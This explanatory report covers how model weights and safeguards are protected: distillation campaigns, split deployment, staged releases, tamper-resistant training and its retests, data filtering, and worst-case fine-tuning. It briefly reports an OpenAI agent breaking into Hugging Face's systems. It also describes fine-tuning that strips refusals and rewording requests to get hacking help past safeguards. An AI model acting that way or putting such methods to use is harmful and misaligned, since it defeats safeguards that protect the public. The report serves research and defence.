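Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, is especially valuable for distillation. A student model trained only on the final answers to hard problems learns little about how to solve new ones. A trace might show which method the teacher tried first, where it found a mistake and how it checked the result.

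Including the reasoning trace also gives the student model more training material. The student learns by predicting each token in the text it receives, so a ten-token answer provides ten predictions to train on, while the same answer with a 2,000-token trace provides 2,010. Not every token is equally useful, but the trace contains far more of the work that led to the answer than the answer alone does.

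Companies therefore have a commercial reason to hide full traces from customers. They may also have a safety reason, because a rival could use the traces to build a capable model without the original's safeguards. But when companies hide the traces, honest customers lose one way of checking how the model reached an answer.

Reasoning traces can be hard to keep private even when the interface does not display them. In *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, Townsend (2026) reports that the security company Xint found a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which condenses a long conversation so that a model can continue it. The flaw let researchers move reasoning traces from one model to another, which could have made distillation cheaper. The finding is not evidence that a rival company used the flaw.

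### The 2026 accusations

US companies had been complaining about distillation by Chinese competitors. On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint cybersecurity advisory about it. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, since at least late 2024. They believe the Chinese government probably knew.

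The advisory alleges that DeepSeek targeted reasoning and other abilities to train its R1 and V3 models, and that Alibaba used distillation to improve Qwen. It says the companies avoided detection by spreading requests across the providers' own APIs, cloud companies and resellers that hide who the customer is. Some allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers, or used proxy services known as "transfer stations" to get around bans on access from China. According to the advisory, if a provider blocked one route, software switched to another.

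The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but they object to the scale, the evasion and the breach of the providers' terms. They also claim that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement".

That last claim is the hardest to assess from the published figures. The extracted text is small compared with the text used in a model's main training. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, and even 10 billion tokens of another model's answers would equal only 0.5% of that. But a small amount of carefully chosen text can have a large effect late in training, as Alpaca's 52,000 examples did. The number of tokens can't establish how good R1 or Qwen would have been without them, or how much money their developers saved.

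Anthropic has published its own figures on campaigns against Claude, which it attributes to seven laboratories based in China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither these figures nor the advisory measures how much China's AI industry as a whole relies on distillation. The best evidence about individual campaigns would be the providers' account and traffic records, but the providers compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders cannot easily check how they linked an account to a particular laboratory.

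China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations the next day. A spokesperson called them groundless and without legal basis, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The ministry described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, and accused the US of a double standard. It threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the US used the issue to suppress Chinese AI companies.

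Both governments describe distillation as a normal technique. The ministry's argument that everyone uses it does not address the allegations about disguised accounts and broken terms. A Chinese model's resemblance to an American one would not prove those allegations either, because the web is full of text from American chatbots and a developer can train on some of it without opening an account.

Providers can try to stop direct distillation campaigns by limiting requests, checking customers' identities and closing suspicious accounts. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers it harder to stop companies from buying other people's conversations. The customers who had those conversations may have used the service normally, and the company buying the records never contacts the provider, so the provider has no account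 to ban. LMSYS trained Vicuna on similar shared conversations in 2023.

The dispute matters for downstream safety because several of the accused companies publish their models' weights. If those models did gain important abilities through distillation from hosted American models, lawfully or not, people can now freely run and modify models with those abilities.

### Splitting a model between user and server

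Split deployment falls between hosting, which keeps all of a model's weights private, and an open-weight release, which makes them all public. The developer gives users some of the model's layers and keeps the others on its own server. The user's computer runs its layers and sends their output to the server, which runs the private layers and returns the result.

Users can study and fine-tune the layers they have, but they need the server to run the full model. The developer can therefore limit requests or cut off access. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers could use this arrangement to watch for problems before a full release. Most research on splitting models has had other aims, such as running large models on small devices or keeping users' data private.

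Speed is one obstacle. A language model produces one token at a time and must finish each step before starting the next. If every token requires a 50-millisecond exchange with the server, a 1,000-token answer adds 50 seconds of waiting to the computing time. The amount of data is less of a problem, because for a model with a width of 8,192, the intermediate numbers for one token take up only about 16 kilobytes at 16 bits each.

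The intermediate numbers can also expose what the user typed. *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026) tested a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, split between two computers, on 256 short passages from Wikipedia. Someone who could see only the intermediate numbers recovered 94.2% of the tokens and 13.7% of the passages in full. With additional information exchanged during training, they recovered 97.4% of the tokens and 37.8% of the passages. Splitting a model therefore does not by itself keep a user's text private from the company running the server, though the rates may differ for current models because GPT-2 is old and small.

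Casper and colleagues discuss two other ways to distribute a model without giving up all control. A developer could lock the weights to secure chips that run only approved software, but few users have such hardware. It could also distribute the weights under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with them without decrypting them. Users would need the developer to encrypt each input. Existing systems can handle only tens of millions of weights, while even the smallest Llama 2 has 7 billion.

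The security of a split model depends on how hard it is to rebuild the private layers. Hiding only the final layer offers little protection if the server returns full scores. The user can compute *h* with the public layers and sees *Wh* in the reply. In the toy model, the user could then calculate *W* exactly from the scores for prompts A and B, without the unknown mixing that limited Carlini and colleagues. For a model with a width of 8,192, about 8,192 independent prompts would be enough, apart from rounding errors.

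Private layers in the middle of a model are harder to solve for, because they involve more than multiplication. A user can still record their inputs and outputs, then train replacements to produce similar outputs. This form of distillation gives the user more information than a hosted model does. The replacements can differ from the developer's weights as long as they work with the layers the user already has. Anole's new output weights worked with the rest of Chameleon in the same way.

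Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct small private portions of a model, although most of that evidence comes from small models. Researchers do not understand well how much harder reconstruction becomes as the developer hides a larger share, or how the difficulty depends on the model's size and design and on which layers are private. Early studies of language models have not measured the effect of changing where the model is divided into public and private parts, nor tested a wide variety of attacks. Hiding more layers probably gives a developer some protection, but no one has established how many are enough.

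## Releasing a model in stages or to selected users

A developer can also publish a complete model in stages, starting with smaller or more restricted versions, or give it only to selected users. Meta's limits on access to LLaMA failed within about a week because approved researchers received the weights themselves. A developer has more control if it keeps the weights on its own servers while it waits to release them.

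### What a delay can buy

During a delay, the developer and its partners can test the model for dangerous abilities and warn the people most exposed to them. Software companies can fix weaknesses that the model would help an attacker find. This work can continue after publication, but it becomes more urgent. The developer can also decide not to publish the weights, an option it permanently loses once they are public.

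The option to stop a release is useful only if a test result could change the developer's decision. A developer that will publish on a fixed date regardless of the results gains only time to prepare. The benefit of a delay also depends on how soon other developers publish similar models. If a rival does so on day 20 of a 60-day delay, the remaining 40 days keep very little from attackers.

Delay also makes researchers and businesses wait longer for a useful tool, and the developer may lose customers. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* estimates that the Chinese company Z.ai takes days to release a finished model, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. Chinese laboratories can use those months to improve their models, so their models look closer to the American ones than they probably are.

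### GPT-2, 2019

OpenAI's GPT-2 is the best-known early example of a staged release. OpenAI announced the model on February 14, 2019, but published only the smallest of its four versions because it feared that people would use the larger ones for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released the other three in stages over almost nine months.

| Release in 2019 | Number of weights |
|---|---:|
| February 14 | 124 million |
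| May | 355 million |
| August 20 | 774 million |
| November 5 | 1.5 billion |

OpenAI first gave the two smaller sizes as 117 million and 345 million, and some accounts still use those figures.

While it waited, OpenAI watched online forums for signs that people planned to misuse the models. It also gave researchers at four institutions early access to the largest version. A team at the Middlebury Institute found that GPT-2 could produce extremist propaganda after fine-tuning on extremist writing. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's news stories out of 10. The largest version averaged 6.91, only slightly higher than the 774-million-weight version's 6.72. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest model's output.

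Others replicated GPT-2 before OpenAI had finished releasing it. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. On August 22, two days after OpenAI's third release, recent Brown University graduates Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen published their own version with 1.5 billion weights. They estimated that the computing cost about $50,000.

OpenAI waited another 11 weeks to publish its largest model. It explained in November that it had kept to its plan, even though other organisations had released larger models in the meantime, to provide a test case of a full staged release. It had found no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have helped, or GPT-2 may have been too weak to interest criminals. The weeks after the Brown release, when anyone could have used a comparable model, slightly favour the second explanation.

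### Claude Mythos Preview, 2026

By 2026 developers were more worried about hacking. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, and limited it to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, reports that about 40 companies received access, including Microsoft, Apple and Google. Anthropic wanted them to strengthen their security before a wider release.

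Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mozilla announced on April 21 that it had used the model to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. The Firefox figure is better evidence that restricting the model's release was useful, because Mozilla also fixed the flaws. It doesn't show how many an attacker could have exploited.

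Defenders might have found some of these flaws anyway. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (June 2026) pointed out that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without models like Mythos.

The restriction failed on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, when a handful of people in a private chat group began using the model, according to a Bloomberg report that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites. The group combined the access of one member, an Anthropic contractor, with a guess about the model's location that drew on information hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks, but it still had access when Bloomberg published the story. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's environment.

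David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, considered such a breach nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. But the group got in through a contractor, so stricter control over the 40 companies' staff would not have stopped it. Lindner also believed that China must already have gained access, though he inferred this from how easily the chat group had got in and offered no direct evidence.

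### Stolen access and stolen weights

The chat group had access to Mythos Preview but not to its weights, so Anthropic could block the members once it found how they were getting in. Any logs would help Anthropic work out what they had asked the model. If the members had shared their access method with other people, closing it would have blocked those people too. Closing an access route or an account does not stop someone who has already copied the weights.

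Cutting off access cannot undo earlier use. Intruders keep any flaws they have found, and they can train another model on saved answers. The developer also has to discover the intrusion before it can cut off access. The group reportedly used Mythos Preview continuously from the day of the announcement until the story appeared, and Anthropic's ability to revoke access did not stop them during that time.

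Legitimate customers can also lose access, so The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) advised businesses to consider keeping a self-hosted open-weight model as a backup, even if it is less capable.

### GLM-5.3, 2026

On August 14, 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after completing security assessments and strengthening the safeguards, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying open weights.

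Z.ai planned to have selected security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings before releasing its weights, and to offer the model's most sensitive hacking functions only to verified users. But it was already selling access to GLM-5.3 through its coding subscription, so the delay restricted access to the weights much more than use of the model. Z.ai had also published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, while the full model's weights were still to come, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026).

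Z.ai has published more about GLM-5.3's abilities than about its safety. The model's documentation, *GLM-5.3* (2026), gives results from three tests of hacking skill. It also describes how Chinese security teams working with Z.ai used its models to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. Z.ai had deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, but was surprised by how quickly the model also learned to plan complete attacks. An unexpected ability like this is a good reason to pause before publishing a model.

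Neither the documentation nor the *GLM-5.3* model card released with the weights reports the partners' findings or any change Z.ai made because of them. The model card lists the same three hacking scores Z.ai announced on August 14, so either the safety work left those abilities intact or Z.ai did not retest the final version.

Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests and monitor GLM-5.3's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals are part of the weights. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after publication, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

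According to Hugging Face's record, Z.ai created the repository for GLM-5.3 on August 25, 11 days after the announcement. *GLM-5.3* (2026), a review by the Italian company noze, treats this as the publication date. Z.ai may have kept the repository private at first, but noze had examined the published files by September 2, so the delay lasted between 11 and 19 days. Anyone can download the weights without approval.

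Published figures for the model's size differ. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, gives 744 billion weights for GLM-5.2, which has the same base model as GLM-5.3. *GLM-5 Scales Up* (2026) gives 744 billion for the earlier GLM-5, so later articles may have carried the number over. Hugging Face counts 753,329,940,480 weights in the GLM-5.3 files. Z.ai stored nearly all of these weights at 8 bits each, and the files take up about 756 GB.

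### How the delays compare

| | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos Preview | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of delay | Almost nine months | No fixed end | 11 to 19 days |
| Who could use the model during the delay | Research partners, for the largest version | About 40 companies, and the chat group | Security partners and paying subscribers |
| Could findings change the decision? | Yes, before each release | Yes, because Anthropic kept the weights | Yes, until publication, but Z.ai had already promised to publish |
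| Did rivals catch up? | Yes, after about six months | Partly, after about two months | Leading closed models were already better at building attacks |

Anthropic continued to restrict access with a later model, Mythos 5. In August it still limited that model to vetted organisations, while the public could use Claude Fable 5, a version of the same model with cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic can keep changing who receives which version for as long as it holds the weights.

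Z.ai left itself less freedom by promising, in a statement quoted by Interconnects, to publish the complete weights once the "necessary safety evaluations" and other preparations were finished. The evaluations could affect the release date, but Z.ai did not name a result that would make it withhold the weights.

GLM-5.2 was the rival that mattered most to Project Glasswing because anyone could download it. Sivesind reports that in June, tests by the security company Semgrep found it roughly comparable to Mythos at finding certain flaws. Glasswing's members therefore had a head start of about two months on that task. Their head start was longer on the harder task of turning flaws into working attacks. In August, Z.ai's own tests still showed GLM-5.3 well behind Mythos 5 at that task.

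Interconnects argues that a delay like Z.ai's barely matters when open weights are coming anyway, from Z.ai or someone else. That is reasonable as a claim about who eventually gets the ability, but the delay could still reduce harm if people used the time to fix their software.

### Whether defenders use the time

After someone finds a flaw in software, they have to report it, the maintainer has to write and test a fix, and users have to install it. Attackers can exploit the flaw on any machine that does not yet have the fix.

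Suppose that every 30 days, half of the machines that are still vulnerable receive the fix. The share still vulnerable after *t* days is:

0.5^(*t* ÷ 30)

After 11 days, 78% of the machines would still be vulnerable, and after 90 days, 12.5% would be. The 30-day figure is only an illustration. Browsers usually update themselves much faster, while hospital equipment and old routers may go years without an update. A two-week delay might therefore be enough for Firefox but do almost nothing for a factory's control system.

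On August 18, a week before the GLM-5.3 repository appeared, Z.ai's public register listed 2,436 vulnerability findings from its models, according to noze's earlier *GLM-5.3* post. Z.ai had disclosed 53 of them, and the other 2,383 (98%) were under embargo, which usually means that the finder has told the maintainer but not the public. Maintainers may already have fixed some of these, so not all were necessarily still open to attack. But they probably could not have dealt with the whole backlog before anyone with the hardware could use GLM-5.3 to look for the same flaws.

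In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and thinks governments should stop relying on restrictions and concentrate on making public and private computer systems more secure. This is a strong argument against treating restricted access as permanent protection, but a weaker one against briefly delaying wider release, because securing those systems takes time and Uren expects it to be a heavy task.

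### Who gets access

Gated access tends to favour large firms. Microsoft, Apple and Google had big security teams before Anthropic admitted them to Project Glasswing. Lindner expects AI-assisted attacks to hurt smaller companies most, because they may be unable to keep up.

Z.ai made a similar objection when it announced GLM-5.3. It argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few providers of closed models should not control them. It promised to audit selected open-source projects and give developers access to its model for defensive work. Z.ai competes with those providers, so the argument also serves its business. Its licence for GLM-5.3 requires companies that sell access to the model to pass a Z.ai security review if their group's annual revenue is above $10 billion.

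Hugging Face's experience supports the objection. In July 2026 the company disclosed that an AI agent from OpenAI had broken into its systems. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate after the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests for help. A gated programme could have approved Hugging Face in advance, but a company already under attack may not have time to apply.

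Large firms' access to a model can also protect people without it. Everyone who installs Mozilla's update gets the 271 Firefox fixes. The benefit is greatest for widely used software whose maker is in the programme. It doesn't extend to software that a small company wrote for itself, or to an open-source component whose only maintainer wasn't invited.

Vetting users also gives a provider information that it cannot get from their requests. Uren describes a hacker who used two hosted models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies while claiming to be running authorised security tests. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. The hacker then reworded the requests and got help anyway. Uren concludes that nobody can tell legitimate security work from criminal hacking without knowing the user's intent.

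Uren uses this case to argue that stricter safeguards on hosted models will not achieve much, but the case also supports checking who the users are. OpenAI and Anthropic now require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws. Registration cannot prove good intentions, but it lets a provider ask a customer who authorised a test and close the account if the answer is false.

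## Training safeguards that survive modification

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, only the safeguards built into those weights are certain to reach every user. Such a safeguard's tamper resistance is the amount of additional training or other modification it can withstand.

Researchers usually measure tamper resistance by how many training steps a safeguard withstands. In each step, the model processes a small batch of examples and the training algorithm updates the weights once. Ordinary refusals have very little resistance, and five steps were enough to undo many of Llama 2's.

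Developers have two main ways to make safeguards harder to remove. They can train a model to resist later fine-tuning, or they can keep dangerous material out of its training data so that an attacker has little to recover.

### Training against a simulated attacker

Ordinary safety training adjusts a model until it behaves well in its current form. Tamper-resistant training adjusts it until it also behaves well after an attack. The developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and looks for the weights, θ, that make this total as small as possible:

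total = a × H(attack(θ)) + b × U(θ)

attack(θ) is the model's weights after the simulated attacker's training steps. H is high when the attacked model performs well on harmful material, and U is high when the original model performs badly on useful tasks. The numbers a and b set how much each term counts.

Suppose one candidate model has H = 8 and U = 1, and another has H = 2 and U = 3. If a and b are both 1, the totals are 9 and 5, so training favours the second model, which is less useful but harder to misuse. If the developer cares more about usefulness and sets b to 4, the totals become 12 and 14, and training favours the first.

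Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, built a method called TAR on this principle. They first trained a model to scramble its internal representations of hazardous text. They then repeated a cycle 750 times in which they simulated 64-step attacks, measured how the attacked model handled the hazardous text, and changed the pre-attack weights to make the same attacks less effective. The training also kept the model's internal representations of harmless text close to the originals.

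The choice of training objective made a large difference. When the researchers tried to increase the attacker's error, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker soon recovered. Training the attacked model to be as uncertain as possible about the next token worked better, and eventually disrupted the whole simulated attack.

Researchers applied TAR to Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct and attacked the resulting model in up to 26 ways, with each attack running for 500 steps by default. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions the model answered correctly. Random guessing would score 25%. The hazard questions cover expert knowledge related to weapons or cyberattacks without asking for anything directly dangerous.

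| Subject | General knowledge, without and with TAR | Hazard questions, without TAR | Hazard questions, with TAR | Hazard questions, with TAR after attacks (average) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Biosecurity | 67.3 → 54.7 | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemical security | 68.2 → 56.5 | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 68.2 → 60.7 | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

An earlier method had lowered the biosecurity score almost as far, to 31.2%, but the attacks raised it back to 64.9%. TAR was therefore a clear advance on these tests, but it also lowered the general knowledge score by about 11 percentage points, a loss few developers would accept in a commercial model.

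TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, harmful prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% against the ordinary model. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

The averages in the table also overstate how well the defence works. TAR was less consistently effective against some kinds of fine-tuning that were not included in its training, and a real attacker can make several attempts and keep whichever works best.

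### Independent retests

Researchers who develop a defence usually choose the attacks they test it against. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) retested TAR and a similar method, RepNoise, using the defended models their developers had published. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples.

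Qi and colleagues ran the attack on RepNoise five times with the same model, data, settings and code, but shuffled the training examples, which the original code had always used in the same order. They found that this randomness alone could make RepNoise fail, and that TAR had the same weakness. Small changes to the training software, the settings or the wording of the test prompts could also make a large difference.

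An attacker can try repeatedly to remove a model's safeguards. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and attempts are independent, 20 attempts have an 88% chance of producing at least one success. A defence that stops 90% of attempts could therefore look strong in a paper but offer little protection against an attacker who keeps trying.

Qi and colleagues compare evaluating tamper resistance to rating a safe. One common rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of tools for 15 minutes. They want developers to similarly state which attacks a safeguard withstood and for how long. They also accept that the two methods may still make attacks harder.

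Researchers who retested TAR examined a version of its paper that claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps. The later version, which cites their retest, claims hundreds. This fits the wider evidence from Casper and colleagues, who found that inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, while other researchers' tests show that the best methods resist only several hundred steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

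In a larger retest, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways and searched through 40 trials for the most effective settings of each attack on each model. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct with added defences, including TAR. The researchers scored answers from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly they met harmful requests. They counted an attack only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general ability, because a badly damaged model may comply with harmful requests but give useless answers.

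At least one attack pushed every model's score above 0.74, and Hossain and colleagues concluded that the defences largely failed. However, the scores measure willingness to answer, so they are weaker evidence about whether TAR achieves its main aim of suppressing specialist knowledge.

Fine-tuning can also restore knowledge that "unlearning" methods try to remove from a trained model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Concordia AI and Z.ai, 2026) cites research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading unlearning methods. These methods seem to hide the knowledge more than they erase it.

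### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Filtering the training data avoids this problem because the model never learns the material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The models had the same design and each trained on 550 billion tokens of text, but the researchers removed documents related to biological threats from some of the training sets.

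The filter had two stages. The first kept documents containing fewer than two terms from a list of specialist words, which was about 92% of the main collection. In the second, a small language model estimated whether each remaining document contained the unwanted material or was ordinary biology.

Screening by keyword first kept the amount of computing low. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, and the second stage used less than 1% as much computing as training the model. For the most heavily filtered model, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document with two or more listed terms. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase, many of them harmless.

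The standard multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology were an unreliable measure of the effect, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. The researchers therefore removed questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone, and also used a harder format in which the model judged each possible answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format.

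They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by fine-tuning them on specialist biology text. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best post-training methods. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text also did not affect the filtered models, though it quickly undid one of the post-training methods. Filtering may therefore protect against the accidental loss of safeguards as well as deliberate attacks.

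O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, but they caution that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss. Their models were also weaker than others of the same size, had not been trained as assistants, and were tested only on multiple-choice questions. The experiment shows that filtering can durably limit a model's knowledge, but it does not show that the limits would hold for a leading model in practical laboratory work.

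Evidence about larger training runs is still indirect. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports experiments that removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. The largest model had 1.8 billion weights, making it smaller than the models in *Deep Ignorance*, but the researchers trained models across a hundredfold range of computing power to look for a trend. Filtering became more effective as the models grew. At the largest size, a filtered model needed about 7,000 times as much computing power to match an unfiltered one on the unwanted subject. It was also ten times as resistant to fine-tuning attacks as a model treated with a leading unlearning method.

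If the trend continues, filtering should work better on leading models than on these small ones. But larger models may learn more from the few documents a filter misses. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether larger models will need more extensive filtering.

### Where filtering falls short

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and included the relevant abstract in each prompt. The filtered models answered well, but they became much less able to use the abstracts after the addition of circuit breaking, a post-training defence that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text. No combination of defences they tested withstood both fine-tuning and information supplied in the prompt.

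The researchers argue that such a model may offer limited extra help, because anyone who can find the right paper can also read it. This argument is less convincing for long tasks in which the model searches for and combines many papers. Human experts search their own fields better than beginners, and the same may be true of models. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

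Filtering also works badly against general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. In two studies that O'Brien and colleagues discuss, models trained without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered models after both had received safety training. Those studies suggested that a model may need some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this applies to tendencies but not to precise scientific facts. A model can pick up rudeness from almost any part of the internet, whereas a specific laboratory technique may appear in only a few documents.

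The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Casper and colleagues add that attempts to remove niche scientific topics have been less successful than attempts to remove a whole field. One plausible reason is that a model can infer a missing detail from related information.

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*, but the two are hard to compare. Besides filtering out hazardous material, OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. To check the effect, its researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data they had not halved. The models performed about equally well on biology, which suggests that halving the data on a subject does little, since the remaining half may contain most of the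 same facts. The comparison does not show what would have happened if OpenAI had removed the subject.

Cybersecurity is the hardest important case for filtering training data. Defenders have to understand how an attacker would exploit a flaw in order to fix it, and much of that understanding comes from ordinary programming knowledge. Removing everything useful to attackers would make a model bad at programming and even worse at security testing. A lighter filter might remove published attack code but leave the model able to work out attacks without it. Casper and colleagues list this overlap between defensive and offensive knowledge as an unsolved problem.

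Developers may also want the ability in their models, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Filtering is more realistic for parts of virology that few customers need.

Developers could instead train a sensitive ability into a separate part of the model and leave that part out of the release. Concordia AI and Z.ai report that researchers have demonstrated this only at small scale.

### What resistance costs an attacker

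O'Brien and colleagues' longest attacks, at ten thousand steps, took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. If each chip rents for an illustrative $3 an hour, the same training speed gives the following figures for a model of that size.

| Steps | Time on two chips | Rental cost |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 10 minutes | $1 |
| 500 | 51 minutes | $5 |
| 5,000 | 8.5 hours | $51 |
| 10,000 | 17 hours | $102 |

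By this measure, running the several hundred training steps that the best post-training defences withstand takes less than an hour and costs a few dollars. Attacking a model 100 times the size for 10,000 steps might cost about $10,000, or less if the model uses only some of its weights for each token, as many large models do. That cost would deter a hobbyist but not a criminal business or a government.

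The filtered models might withstand more than 10,000 training steps, which was the most the researchers tried. The researchers doubt that computing power is the main obstacle, because someone able to run 100 steps already has the hardware, software and skill to run thousands more.

Good training data may be harder to get. The biology text used in the attacks came from a project whose datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help to assemble something comparable. That text was a fairly harmless substitute, and dangerous material could be even harder to collect. But nobody has measured how much effort an attacker would need, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether data is a meaningful barrier.

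Refusal training and data filtering differ most in what an attacker needs to undo them. Fine-tuning on a few examples can restore answers that a model was trained to refuse, but to restore knowledge that was filtered out of the training data, the attacker has to supply it. That takes some expertise, which a beginner lacks.

Even when safeguards are hard to remove, only one attacker has to succeed, because others can then download the modified model, as Concordia AI and Z.ai point out. The difficulty may delay the first such copy and reduce the number of people who try to make one.

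### Testing the worst case before release

No safeguard reliably survives modification, so a developer also needs to know what its model could do without safeguards. In worst-case testing, the developer fine-tunes the model for misuse before deciding whether to publish it. Testing only the version planned for release can be misleading. For example, gpt-oss scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer.

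*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b. The researchers imagined an attacker who had a skilled team, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. Acting as that attacker, they trained the model to stop refusing requests, which reduced its refusal rate almost to zero with no loss of general ability. They then trained one version to perform as well as possible in biology and another in hacking.

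The biology version of gpt-oss improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused and partly because it had learned to use a web browser better. The researchers compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its high-risk threshold. On OpenAI's own tests, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. The two were about level on tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. The modified model was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

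The modified gpt-oss generally scored highest of the open-weight models compared, but often by a small margin. It averaged 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek R1-0528 on SecureBio's tests and roughly matched Kimi K2 on one of OpenAI's tests. On most of the tests, another open-weight model already did about as well as the unmodified gpt-oss.

Training the model for hacking improved its results on professional-level challenges only slightly, by less than the margin of error, and it remained behind o3. In simulated computer networks, every model failed every task unless the researchers gave it hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach. A later model that is better at long tasks could therefore be better at hacking without special training.

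Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities available in open-weight models but would not advance them substantially. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. The researchers worked for OpenAI, which wanted to release it, but some of their choices made gpt-oss look more dangerous. For example, they did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so those models could probably be made more dangerous than the comparison suggests.

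The study may also have underestimated the danger because the researchers used fairly small specialist datasets and simple tools, and did not try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Their result shows what one capable team achieved, and a different team might get further.

If developers judge each new model only against existing ones, they may accept a series of small increases in risk that can add up to a large one. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend judging the absolute level of risk as well.

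Few developers have published anything similar. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for misuse before release, though their survey mainly covers models from 2025. Outsiders can test modified copies later, as Anthropic did with GLM-5.3, but too late to affect the release.

In its November 2026 framework with Concordia AI, Z.ai calls testing under hostile fine-tuning a necessary step for an open-weight release and cites OpenAI's study as an example. However, the framework's account of GLM-5.3's release does not mention any version that Z.ai had trained for misuse.

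## Control after release: removal, tracing, licences and law

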